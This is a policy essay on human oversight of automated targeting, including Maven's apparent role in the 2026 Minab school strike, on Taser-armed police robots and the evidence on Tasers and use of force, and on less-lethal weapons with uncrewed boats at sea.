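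Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error in an organisation that routinely defaulted to the automated settings. Automation bias is part of the explanation, but even a sceptical crew would have struggled in the position of the one that shot down the Tornado. That crew had the authority to hold fire, but they believed a missile was coming at them and might kill them if they didn't shoot. They also had little time, and most of what they knew about the target came from the system that had misidentified it.

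### Review times in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person and checking dozens of people a day. Sources said the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied that the process worked this way and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

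Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, citing later reporting by The Washington Post. They say the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. The public evidence doesn't establish how long a typical review took, and practice may have varied between units and from month to month.

The two accounts are closer than they seem. If commanders decided in advance that a certain score was good enough, they had made much of the decision about every person above that score before an analyst opened the file, so the analyst's review could be short. The commanders would then be more responsible, and it is possible that nobody considered the particular man.

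### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults killed, and a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths.

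The first explanation for the strike was outdated intelligence. The Pentagon believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. CNN, as summarised in Particle News' *Pentagon probes AI role after US strike on Iranian school*, reported that an intelligence database still listed the building as military although it had been a school since at least 2016. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably a common human error rather than new technology.

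Later reports added that people had missed or ignored warnings. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed CNN's report that, according to three sources, the Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts to re-verify old intelligence and officials bypassed them for "expediency". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, describes a missed note that identified the building as a school.

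In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), the review found that outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's AI system, Maven, had contributed to the strike. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, published that month, reported that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. By November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) was describing the company as having turned its attention to civilian protection.

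All of these accounts could be true at once. An old record could have labelled the school a base, an official could have dismissed the warning about the record's age, and Maven could have passed the record on as a proposal that looked complete. Palantir denies that its program malfunctioned. The review reportedly found that people relied on the program too much, which they could have done even if it worked as designed. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that former officials made a similar point about the war in general. They said the systems largely did what their programmers intended, and the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

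Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, insisted that humans had approved the Minab strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They may well be right, but what that person could check matters more. If the person could confirm the target only by looking it up in the database it came from, the check would not have caught the mistake.

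Reviewers may also have been short of time. O'Connor reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. One person reviewing 1,000 targets over 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty people split evenly between two 12-hour shifts would have about 14 minutes. The figure of 20 is only a guess, though Kahn and colleagues note that an American army corps once used Maven to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people with just 20. Planners usually prepare the opening strikes of a war well in advance, so reviewers may have had weeks. If they did, the failure to look again at a fixed building is harder to excuse.

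Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the attacker's use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. The UN mission went further and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Neither finding depends on whether Maven proposed the target, because people are responsible for verifying it.

The official inquiry has not yet publicly settled any of this. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command, the regional headquarters, in April. An official quoted in Egypt Independent said the delay since then was because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported pressure from Congress in July. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the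 Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the findings would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon still had not published them by late November, so what the public knows about AI's part comes mostly from unnamed officials, some of whom may have reason to blame or defend the software.

### When the software is right

People also kill by overruling a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and her co-authors, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead. Giving humans the final decision means accepting that they will sometimes make this kind of mistake.

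Software could also catch mistakes that tired analysts miss, and in principle it could have caught the one at Minab. It may not catch such mistakes in practice. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. The program has probably improved since. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, studied the early use of AI in American targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm; civilian harm rose when its use began. The rise weakens any confident claim that AI made those strikes safer, but it doesn't show that the software was responsible, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017.

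A program that is less accurate than a human analyst can still help if people use its disagreements with the analyst to decide where to look again. Suppose the analyst answers a yes-or-no question correctly 84 per cent of the time, the program does so 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If the analyst gives way whenever they disagree, accuracy falls to 60 per cent. If someone instead takes a new photograph after each disagreement, and the photograph gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time, accuracy rises to about 91 per cent. The army would need a new photograph in 43 per cent of cases. The gain depends on the errors being independent. If the analyst and the program rely on the same outdated database, they will agree on the wrong answer where it is out of date.

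### Making approval count

A second source is therefore the most promising remedy, provided it is independent of the first. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want targets checked automatically against public services such as Google Maps, with any mismatch sent to a person. A public map that marked a school would have been enough to trigger such a review at Minab. Public maps also have gaps and errors, and an enemy could add a false school to protect a base, so a mismatch should lead to a review rather than automatic cancellation.

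The ignored alerts suggest that an official who can dismiss a message with a click will do so on a busy day. The software could instead block a target from going forward until someone has recorded and signed a new check. The delay would do little harm if the target is a building that has been there for ten years, but people could die if it is a rocket launcher about to fire. An army would therefore need an exception for urgent targets and would have to stop commanders from calling everything urgent.

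Forced delay also has some experimental support. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study in which making people think before accepting a program's advice reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. They suggest a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. Making people commit to an answer first is not enough, since participants in the researchers' own experiments did so and still usually changed their answer when the machine's advice differed. Extra time is also of limited use if the operator spends it looking at the same picture.

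Training looks worthwhile, given the cadets' results, and it is cheap. It should probably include practice on cases where the actual software is wrong, because a lecture on automation bias doesn't teach anyone what that software's mistakes look like. Airport X-ray software sometimes inserts an image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they catch. An army could similarly plant false targets among real proposals, as long as a separate safeguard made it impossible to fire at one. A police force could do the same with recorded alerts.

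Planted errors would also show whether operators feel free to refuse. If operators catch the errors in training but approve them on duty, the problem is their workload or their superiors, and more training won't fix it. Their organization would need to give each operator fewer requests or stop expecting operators to explain their refusals.

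## Whether less-lethal police robots replace guns or add new uses of force

Supporters of robots with less-lethal weapons argue that the robots would save people whom frightened officers now shoot. Critics answer that police use a weapon more often when it is quick and safe for them to use. Both could be right, since robots might prevent a few shootings but also shock or spray many people whom no officer would have shot.

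### The case for restraint

Rick Smith founded and runs Axon, the American company that makes the Taser. In June 2022, less than ten days after a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, he announced plans for drones armed with Tasers. Axon (2022) aimed to incapacitate a gunman within 60 seconds. Smith said "the only viable response" at the time was another person with a gun.

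Smith (2022), in *How non-lethal armed drones can help address school shootings*, compared the drones to fire sprinklers. He proposed that civilian drones never be able to kill, that a trained law-enforcement official make each decision to use force, and that a committee review every use. In a press release carried by Police1, he called such a drone "far safer than sending an armed human being into a volatile setting".

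The argument that less-lethal robots could replace guns is that officers may shoot to save their own lives, but nobody needs to kill anyone to save a robot. Enemark (2021), in *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing*, notes that police have shot people who made a sudden movement and turned out to be reaching for a phone. A remote operator can wait to see what the person is reaching for. Enemark also cites Northern Ireland, where police used much less force after they received body-length shields and fireproof overalls. This suggests that better-protected officers can use less force, though an officer behind a shield, unlike a remote operator, is still close enough to talk and make an arrest.

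Operators may still fear for other people. If a man is holding a knife to a hostage, the operator may feel as much pressure to act as an officer in the room would. In a school shooting, which is Smith's example, the operator can't delay. The point about fear is strongest when someone threatens only the police or himself, such as a man alone in a parked car with a gun.

Distance also gives officers time. If they back away from the car while a robot watches it, the man may calm down or a negotiator may arrive. The robot does not need to be armed for this. Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent camera drones to emergency calls since 2018, and Isaacs and colleagues report that the programme has responded to more than 16,000 calls. Enemark mentions a Californian case in which officers used a drone to view the scene from safety after a man was suspected of firing a gun at his family.

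Arming the robot helps only if waiting fails or is too dangerous. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives the Taser 7's maximum range as 25 feet, and officers usually need to be closer to hit reliably. Someone with a gun is very dangerous at that distance, so police often rely on firearms instead. A robot could carry the Taser into range while officers stay behind cover.

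Friedman and colleagues point out that mass shooters often wear body armour, which can make a Taser useless. A failed shock might also provoke a man who had been sitting still.

Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, report that American police killed more than 1,200 people in 2024, 97 per cent of them with firearms. If using the robot instead prevented even one in twenty of those gun deaths, it would save nearly 60 people a year. But the robot has to be there in time, and it would rarely be present at a traffic stop like the one in which an officer killed Daunte Wright.

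### Axon's plan and the resignations

In 2021, well before Uvalde, Axon consulted its AI Ethics Board, an independent advisory panel, about a planned Taser called ION that could attach to drones and other robots. According to The Record, the board quickly ruled out using it for crowd control at protests or for patrolling the border. The members then spent over a year considering the use they found most persuasive, which was deploying ION when police would otherwise fire a gun because getting close was too dangerous.

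They designed a small pilot programme with strict conditions. A human would have to decide on every shot, so an operator could not tell the drone in advance to fire at anyone holding a gun. The Taser would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that the shot complied with policy, and the operator would have to be at the scene. Even so, the board voted eight to four against the pilot in May 2022.

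The four who voted for it thought these safeguards reduced the risks enough to justify a trial in a few cities, given how many people police shoot. The eight who voted against it also took the possibility of saving lives seriously, but they had doubts, mostly about the police. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and a pilot designed for an ideal agency would reveal little about the others. Written rules also do nothing unless someone enforces them. Friedman and colleagues cite a study of Florida, where in an average year just under 1,100 officers fired by one agency were working for another.

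Less than three weeks after the vote, Smith announced the school drones, a use the board had never assessed. Fortune (2022) described a concept video in which the drones were stored in ceiling housings that looked like smoke detectors. A teacher would press a panic button, and a trained pilot would fly the drone remotely. Smith suggested that each drone might carry up to four Taser darts. Axon later suggested that every door would need an opening for the drone to fly through.

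Nine of the 12 members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that the drone had "no realistic chance" of solving the problem of mass shootings, and objected to the constant camera surveillance it would need. Smith then paused the project. In a statement quoted by Police Magazine, he said he had given the delivery date to show what could be possible, not as a launch timetable.

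Axon did not give up the idea of a Taser drone. By January 2023, according to Friedman and colleagues, Smith was talking to teachers and policymakers to make armed drones more acceptable. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that Axon had since bought a maker of military drones. Isaacs and colleagues add that this maker sells a drone attachment that produces a burst of five 165-decibel bangs, louder than a handgun. The purchase does not show that Axon had restarted work on a Taser drone.

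Despite the resignations, Smith and the board both wanted a human to make each decision, a ban on lethal weapons and a review after every use. They disagreed about whether police would keep to such limits once they had the drones.

### Why cheap force may spread

Ba and Grogger (2018), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, model how an officer chooses what force to use. The officer weighs the time each option takes, the risk of being injured, concern about hurting the suspect and the chance of being punished afterwards, then picks the option for which these add up to the least. In their model, officers who have only words, hands and a gun talk to people who resist a little, grab those who resist more and shoot at the most dangerous.

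A Taser can replace the gun in some encounters because it is less likely to kill or to get the officer into trouble. It can also replace hands-on force, because the officer doesn't have to wrestle anyone. Officers may also use it instead of talking, because talking is slow. Researchers call this risk "lazy cop syndrome".

Suppose an officer dealing with a stubborn man scores the drawbacks of each option and picks the lower total. Talking scores 10 points, all for time. Shocking him with a handheld Taser scores 2 for time, 5 for the risk of getting hurt while close to him and 4 for the risk of a complaint, for a total of 11, so the officer talks. Using a robot removes the risk of getting hurt and lowers the total for a shock to 6, so the officer shocks him even though the man has done nothing different. If a supervisor questioned every shock closely enough to add 5 points, the total would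 return to 11 and the officer would talk again.

Distance may also weaken operators' moral restraint in using force. Friedman and colleagues cite a concern from research on military drones that people on a screen seem less human, and that operators who decide in teams feel less responsible. The evidence from policing is mixed. *‘Drones for good’*, an interview-based study of the Dutch national police drone team, found that officers felt remote from their core task of serving and protecting people but stayed strongly committed to its values.

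As with the school drones, the operator of an armed robot usually has no option between talking and using a shock or spray. Enemark notes that police most often use the kinds of force these robots lack, such as pushing someone or holding an arm.

Critics also expect armed robots to spread to new places. Techdirt's *Company That Turned ‘Excited Delirium’ Into A Thing Thinks It Can Prevent* (2022) quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation's warning that armed drones would "mission-creep" into everyday policing. Early marketing gives this some support, because the customers were not mainly looking for an alternative to shooting armed people. In 2014, according to Enemark, the South African company Desert Wolf began offering mining companies a drone with pepper balls and paintballs for use on striking workers, and police in the Indian city of Lucknow reportedly bought five the next year.

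The Taser's history is a better guide because almost every American police agency now has it. Several large departments bought more Tasers in the hope of reducing shootings. But in a sample of 2,348 incidents in which police used less-lethal weapons, only 18 per cent of the people they used them on were armed (Petersen, Koper and colleagues, 2024, *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters*). Police used electric-shock weapons in 72 per cent of these incidents. Police do sometimes shoot unarmed people, and an unarmed person can be dangerous, but in most of these incidents the less-lethal weapon probably replaced a struggle, a baton or more talking rather than a shooting.

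### Patrol officers in Chicago

Chicago provides some of the best evidence on whether Tasers replace guns. Until March 2010, only sergeants and field training officers carried them. The police department then issued about 400 Tasers to patrol officers. Ba and Grogger compared the change in patrol officers' use of force with the change among the sergeants and trainers, who had Tasers throughout. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a rise in crime, should cancel out. The records they used cover 36,112 incidents from 2005 to 2015, including 733 with firearms.

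In the first two and a half years, total force by patrol officers rose by about 10 per cent relative to the comparison group, though the result was only marginally significant. Officers used somewhat less low-level force, but the new Taser incidents exceeded that reduction. In late 2012 the department bought a new Taser model and retrained its officers. By then Axon had added material on health risks and officers' legal liability to its training. Ba and Grogger estimate that Tasers reduced total force by 14 per cent after the retraining.

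The 14 per cent fall depends heavily on the comparison group, the sergeants. Patrol officers' reported uses of force hardly changed, from 2.59 per 100 officers a month before they got Tasers to 2.63 after the retraining, while the sergeants' rate rose from 1.62 to 2.03. Tasers reduced force only if the patrol officers' rate would otherwise have risen as the sergeants' did. The earlier increase depends less on this assumption, because patrol officers' own rate also rose, to 3.12.

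Ba and Grogger found no significant fall in the use of firearms in either period, and they reached the same conclusion in a separate analysis of the policy change, *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019). But firearm incidents were so rare, at about 0.05 per 100 officers a month, that a real effect would be easy to miss. After the retraining, the estimated change was a fall of 0.016 with a standard error of 0.014, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of more than three quarters to a rise of about a fifth.

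Officers were injured in a smaller share of incidents once they had Tasers. The share of incidents in which suspects were injured did not fall, and the total number of injured suspects did not change significantly. The records don't show how severe the injuries were, and they leave out juveniles, so they are a poor guide to what would happen in schools.

Other American evidence on guns is limited. Ba and Grogger describe a training exercise in which 17 of 32 officers without Tasers used their firearms against a potentially lethal attack, compared with 7 of 32 officers with Tasers. The difference shows that officers can use Tasers in place of guns. Friedman and colleagues caution that nobody in the exercise was in danger, so the officers may have behaved differently than they would on the street.

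### The City of London trial

*The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”*, by Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in the City of London Police, which covers the capital's financial district. Officers who carried Tasers used force 48 per cent more often than officers on shifts without them. Unarmed colleagues who worked alongside the Taser carriers used force 19 per cent more often.

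According to the University of Cambridge, researchers randomly assigned a Taser-carrying officer to 400 shifts between June 2016 and June 2017 and compared them with 400 shifts that had none. Police dealt with 5,981 incidents over the year but drew a Taser only nine times and fired it twice. Almost all the additional force was therefore of other kinds, such as restraint, handcuffs and spray. Neither injuries to suspects nor complaints increased.

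Ariel's explanation is the "weapons effect", in which the sight of a weapon makes some people more aggressive. On this account, suspects who saw the Taser became more hostile, and the officers responded with more force. This differs from the argument that police use force more often when a weapon makes it easier, because the officers hardly used the Taser. The trial measured how often police used force but not why, so other explanations are possible. The officers carrying Tasers may also have felt more confident about stepping in.

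The researchers support their explanation by noting that assaults on officers doubled, from three on shifts without Tasers to six on shifts with them. This is weak evidence because, if Tasers made no difference and each of the nine assaults was equally likely to fall on either kind of shift, at least six would fall on Taser shifts about a quarter of the time. The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, objected in PoliticsHome's *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research* that the police force was small and unusual and the counts were low.

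The 48 per cent figure is also hard to interpret because the trial randomised shifts, not officers. Friedman and colleagues raise this problem about a British trial that is apparently the same one, though they give its overall increase as 23 per cent. If more aggressive officers signed up for Taser training first, they might have used more force with or without the weapon. That would not easily explain why their unarmed colleagues also used more force, although working with an aggressive partner might.

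The trial can't show whether Tasers replace guns, because most British officers don't carry guns. Friedman and colleagues cite a recent year in which police killed three people in England and Wales. In a country with so few police killings, an armed robot could prevent very few shootings, and almost any increase in other force would outweigh the benefit.

### Newer reviews and injury rates

Jefferys and colleagues screened 4,510 records for rigorous American studies of reforms meant to reduce police use of force or complaints against officers. They found only 18, and only one of those tested adding or banning an intermediate weapon such as the Taser. On average, the reforms were followed by 11 per cent fewer uses of force, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than half of the studies were about body cameras, so the average is of almost no use for judging Tasers.

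More is known about injuries. Petersen and colleagues used records from 17 large American police agencies and adjusted for differences between incidents, such as whether the person had a weapon. They estimate that electric-shock weapons put the person in hospital or killed them in 13 per cent of cases. The figure was 4 per cent for chemical agents, 16 per cent for impact weapons such as batons and rubber bullets, and 37 per cent for police dogs. Three of the 2,348 people in the study died.

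The chemical agents in this study were mostly handheld pepper spray, so the results don't show that every robot with pepper would be much safer than one with a Taser. Petersen and colleagues counted less-lethal projectiles as impact weapons, so a robot that shoots pepper balls may belong nearer to the 16 per cent for impact weapons than to the 4 per cent for chemical agents. A robot that sprays gel from close range is more like an officer using a can of pepper spray, unless it also hits the person.

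### What carries over to robots

The finding on guns applies least well to robots. Handheld Tasers may have failed to reduce shootings in Chicago because officers couldn't safely get within range of the people they shot, and a robot is meant to solve that problem. Supporters can fairly argue that nobody has tested their main claim. The Chicago result is still a warning, because departments once expected handheld Tasers to reduce shootings too.

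The finding that a new weapon can increase total force applies better to robots. A robot removes most of the operator's risk, and in Ba and Grogger's model, lower risk makes force more attractive. A bomb-disposal robot that takes half an hour to arrive would mostly go to long stand-offs, where a shooting is a real possibility. A drone sent to ordinary emergency calls would encounter far more people, most of whom police would never have shot. Whether a robot replaces guns or adds force may therefore depend as much on how police dispatch it as on its weapon.

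Chicago's experience also suggests that retraining can limit the increase, though the department changed its Taser model at the same time. If officers held back because they learned about their legal liability, a robot operator who expects a serious review might hold back too.

Ariel's remedy for the weapons effect was to keep the Taser out of sight. Hiding a robot's weapon would be awkward because a person who doesn't know the robot is armed has had no real warning, and may let it come close on false pretences, as Micah Johnson apparently did in Dallas. The ethics board wanted police drones to carry clear markings. It is unclear whether people would find a marked, armed robot more or less threatening than an officer with a Taser.

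Whether the robots' benefits outweigh their harms depends heavily on how many shootings they prevent, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a city's robots prevent two shootings a year but also shock 200 people whom officers would otherwise have talked to or held. At the rate Petersen and colleagues estimate, about 26 of the 200 would go to hospital or die. At the death rate in their sample, there would be one additional death roughly every four years. Many people would accept that in return for two fewer shootings a year. If the robots prevented no shootings, the city would have the 26 serious cases with no reduction in shootings. The true number of serious cases might be lower than 26, since these would be milder encounters and some police forces may send people to hospital only as a precaution.

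### Surrendering to a robot

A person facing an officer can say "I live here" or "the gun is in the kitchen" and get an answer. A robot with a speaker and microphone allows some of this exchange, and police already negotiate by telephone. But a drone's rotors are loud, and someone who is deaf, drunk, in a mental health crisis or unable to speak the operator's language may not understand that the operator is giving orders through it or listening for a reply. An officer at the scene can notice the confusion more easily and try a gesture.

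In *"Hands Up, Don't Shoot!"* (2016), the philosopher Peter Asaro considers robots that would decide for themselves whether to use force. He accepts that a program might learn to recognise raised hands, but argues that the legal rules on police force require much subtler judgements. A human operator can make those judgements, though only from what the robot's camera and microphone pick up.

Even if the operator recognises a surrender, no officer is there to accept it. Enemark argues that an officer at the scene of a hostage-taking can negotiate face to face and take the hostage-taker into custody at once. With a robot, a man who wants to give up has to put down his weapon and then wait, or walk towards officers he may not be able to see. If he moves the wrong way, the operator may think he has changed his mind.

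The Taser makes this harder because it makes muscles contract involuntarily, so a person can't obey an order to show their hands during the shock. A standard shock lasts about five seconds, and officers try to put on handcuffs during or just after it. A robot can't handcuff anyone, so if no officer is close enough, the operator can only hope that the person stays down, or shock them again. The board's rule that the operator must be at the scene would help if other officers were also near enough to make the arrest. Smith's ceiling drones would often have been used with no officer near the gunman.

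Robots can help end a stand-off without a shot. Isaacs and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a barricaded suspect. The robot took his gun with its arm, which is closer to an officer grabbing the gun by hand than to an officer firing a Taser.

An armed person may also shoot at the robot. In March 2024, someone barricaded in a house in Barnstable, Massachusetts, knocked over a state police robot dog and shot it three times. Police later used tear gas and made an arrest. The shots might have killed an officer if one had gone in first, which is a good argument for sending robots. The robot was unarmed, and it is hard to know whether arming it would have ended the stand-off sooner or led to more shooting.

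People may be readier to shoot at a robot than at an officer, since destroying a machine seems less serious. Officers do not need to return fire to protect a robot. But if officers outside hear the shots and respond as if they were under attack themselves, the robot will have helped cause the kind of shooting it was supposed to prevent. Police would need to decide beforehand that shots at a robot justify lethal force only if they endanger a person.

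Crowds are a different problem because one person can't surrender for everyone. Enemark thinks people may become angrier when a drone uses force on them and there is no officer to confront or appeal to. Tear gas can also cause panic or a stampede, and the drone's operator can't open a way out.

### Who would face the robots

The people who already experience the most police force would probably face the robots most often. The economist Roland Fryer found in 2016 that Black and Hispanic people were more than 50 per cent more likely than white people to experience non-lethal force in encounters with police. Taking the circumstances of the encounters into account reduced the gap but did not remove it. He found no racial difference in police shootings, a result that other researchers have disputed.

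If Fryer is right about both shootings and less-lethal force, robots could widen the overall racial gap in police use of force. Any reduction in shootings would be spread roughly in line with police encounters, while any additional shocks and spray would fall more heavily on Black and Hispanic people. This could happen without any change in bias. In Chicago, about three quarters of incidents involved at least one Black person, both before and after patrol officers got Tasers, and Ba and Grogger conclude that Tasers did not make the disproportion worse. But if that share stays the same while total force rises, about three quarters of the additional incidents will also involve Black people.

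Where a city or school system puts its robots would affect who gets hurt, even if every operator treated people alike. Smith's drones depended on a network of cameras, and Friedman and colleagues cite research in which Black students were four times as likely as others to attend a heavily monitored school.

### What a trial would need to record

The Policing Project wants a moratorium on all force by police robots while researchers study the effects. Some of those effects will be hard to study without a trial, and a badly designed trial could lead people to overestimate or underestimate them.

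A trial should compare three kinds of response to similar calls: officers alone, officers with an unarmed robot, and officers with an armed one. Comparing only the first and last would attribute to the weapon any effects of the robot's camera and the distance it gives officers. Police would need to assign the response at random before anyone knew the outcome, and to report every call, including those where they sent a robot and nobody used force.

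Police shootings are too rare for a small pilot to show whether robots reduce them. Suppose one in every 100 stand-offs ends in a police shooting and an armed robot would halve that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 4,700 stand-offs with the robot and 4,700 without it. If the robot also raised the share of stand-offs involving less-lethal force from 10 to 15 per cent, about 700 in each group would be enough to detect the increase. A robot that reduced shootings could therefore look like a failure for years, because the increase in less-lethal force would be detectable long before the fall in shootings.

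Researchers could get an earlier answer by counting how often officers point a gun at someone, which happens much more often than a shooting. If officers with an armed robot rarely point their guns and those with an unarmed one often do, the robot's weapon is probably replacing some lethal force. If both groups point their guns equally often and the first group also uses the robot's weapon, it is probably adding force.

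The ethics board asked for video of each complete incident and for data on how accurately the system identified and hit people, how often police used force and how cases ended. For each use of force, a trial should also record:

- whether the person had a weapon, and who else was in danger
- what warning the robot gave, and whether the person could hear and understand it
- how long the operator waited before using force, and what the officers had planned to do without the robot
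- how many shocks or bursts the operator used, and whether the person was trying to surrender
- what injuries medical staff found, and how long an officer took to reach the person
- the person's age and race, and whether they were in a mental health crisis.

A trial's results also depend on which police departments take part. Jefferys and colleagues found the clearest reductions in force where officers or departments had volunteered for a reform, though that result comes from only two studies. A department that volunteers for an armed-robot trial, writes careful rules and expects researchers to watch every video may get better results than one that buys the same robot three years later. A trial should therefore include some departments that are less keen, and keep collecting data after researchers stop supervising.

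## Less-lethal weapons and uncrewed systems in military operations

Soldiers at a checkpoint and sailors on a ship often face the same problem as police. Someone is approaching, they don't know why, and they have few options between shouting an order and shooting. American forces have had a written policy on less-lethal weapons, which are meant to provide such options, since at least 1996. Uncrewed systems could give troops more time and distance to use these weapons, but they could also combine them with lethal ones.

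### Force between presence and killing

The Pentagon's Joint Intermediate Force Capabilities Office says its programme develops tools "between presence and lethal effects". Defense Opinion's *Why DoD Needs Greater Focus on Non-Lethal Weapons, Intermediate Force Capabilities* lists the main kinds: devices that send sound over long distances, produce a dazzling glare, disable engines, entangle propellers or make skin feel hot. The best-known heat beam is the Active Denial System, which warms the outermost layer of skin until the person moves away. American forces took one to Afghanistan in 2010 and brought it home without using it.

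The American rules are in the Department of Defense directive *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013, amended 2018). It defines a non-lethal weapon as one designed and mainly used to incapacitate people or equipment immediately while minimising deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage. A rifle doesn't qualify, even when it is aimed only at a boat's engine. A non-lethal weapon's effects should also be reversible, which is usually measured by the time and effort the target needs to recover.

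Under the directive, a commander who has these weapons has no duty to use them, and the standard for using lethal force stays the same, so buying them does not oblige anyone to kill less. A sailor who shoots without trying the dazzling laser first has not broken the directive, provided the shot would have been lawful on a ship with no laser. This rule is sensible because crews might leave the laser ashore if carrying it made self-defence harder to justify.

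NATO researchers have studied less-lethal weapons for about 20 years. One study, SAS-094, looked at combat operations and concluded that these weapons could give soldiers more time and space to make decisions as a confrontation escalated. *Gaming Intermediate Force Capabilities*, by Dobias, Christensen and Freid, reports that two NATO technology exercises supported this conclusion. The paper also describes two wargames, one in which a naval task force dealt with hostile acts short of open war, and another in which a NATO group faced opponents in a country where it was training local forces.

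Exercises and games can show whether officers find a use for the tools. They are much weaker evidence of how the people targeted would react, because a player acting as a fisherman already knows what the glare means. To learn whether the tools save lives, an army would have to compare how many people its patrols shoot when they have the tools and when they don't.

### A boat that keeps coming

Small boats can threaten warships, but crews can also mistake harmless boats for attackers. In October 2000, two men brought a boat full of explosives alongside the destroyer USS Cole in Aden, Yemen, and killed 17 of its crew. In July 2012, a security team on an American supply ship, USNS Rappahannock, fired on a small boat near Dubai and killed an Indian fisherman. The US Navy said the team had tried non-lethal warnings first, but survivors said they had received none. Both accounts may be truthful,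 since people can easily miss a warning signal.

A worked example shows how much a crew can learn from boats' responses to warnings. Suppose 1,000 small boats head towards a warship and one of them is attacking. A call by radio and loud hailer turns away 80 per cent of the harmless boats. A dazzling laser turns away 80 per cent of those that remain, and warning shots turn away 90 per cent of the rest. At each step, an attacker has a one in ten chance of giving up.

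| After this step | Harmless boats still coming | Attackers still coming (on average) | Chance that a boat still coming is attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sighting | 999 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Radio and loud hailer | 200 | 0.9 | 0.4% |
| Dazzling laser | 40 | 0.81 | 2% |
| Warning shots | 4 | 0.73 | 15% |

Nearly all the harmless boats have left after the warnings, but a boat that has ignored all three is still probably harmless. If shooting a harmless boat would kill four fishermen, and a successful attack would kill 17 sailors, the formula gives a firing threshold of 4/(4 + 17), or 19 per cent. The chance that this boat is attacking is 15 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the crew should not yet shoot to kill.

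The real chance of an attack may be lower still, because the example assumes that someone who missed one warning might notice the next. A man asleep at the tiller may miss every warning, and a crew whose throttle has jammed can't stop even if they notice one. If ten of the 999 harmless boats can't respond to any warning, about 14 are still approaching after the warning shots, and the chance of an attack falls to 5 per cent.

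The steps also differ in how much the crew can learn from the boat's response. The crew learns very little when a boat doesn't answer the radio, since many small boats don't have one. A laser's glare is harder to miss, but it may stop the helmsman from seeing where to turn, so the boat may keep coming because of the laser. A device that entangles the propeller stops the boat whether or not the helmsman responds, and gives the crew time to find out whether he is a fisherman or a bomber. If it works reliably, it is probably more useful than another warning.

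Time limits all of this, because a boat at 30 knots covers a kilometre in about 65 seconds and a car at 50 km/h covers 100 metres in about seven. In March 2005, American soldiers at a temporary checkpoint near Baghdad shone a spotlight at an approaching car and, within seconds, opened fire. They killed Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer who had just secured a hostage's release. Italian investigators criticised the lack of signs warning drivers about the checkpoint.

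### Sending an uncrewed boat to meet it

If the warship stations an uncrewed boat two kilometres ahead, it gains about 130 seconds to respond to a boat approaching at 30 knots. The uncrewed boat can give the first warnings from there, and its camera may show whether the approaching boat is carrying nets or drums of explosive. If the crew misjudges and a bomber blows up the uncrewed boat, nobody on the ship dies. While the ship is out of reach, lethal force would prevent almost no harm, so the probability of an attack needed to justify firing is close to 100 per cent. This is a stronger argument for robots than most of those from policing, where the person in danger is often a hostage or a pupil, who isn't protected by keeping officers at a distance.

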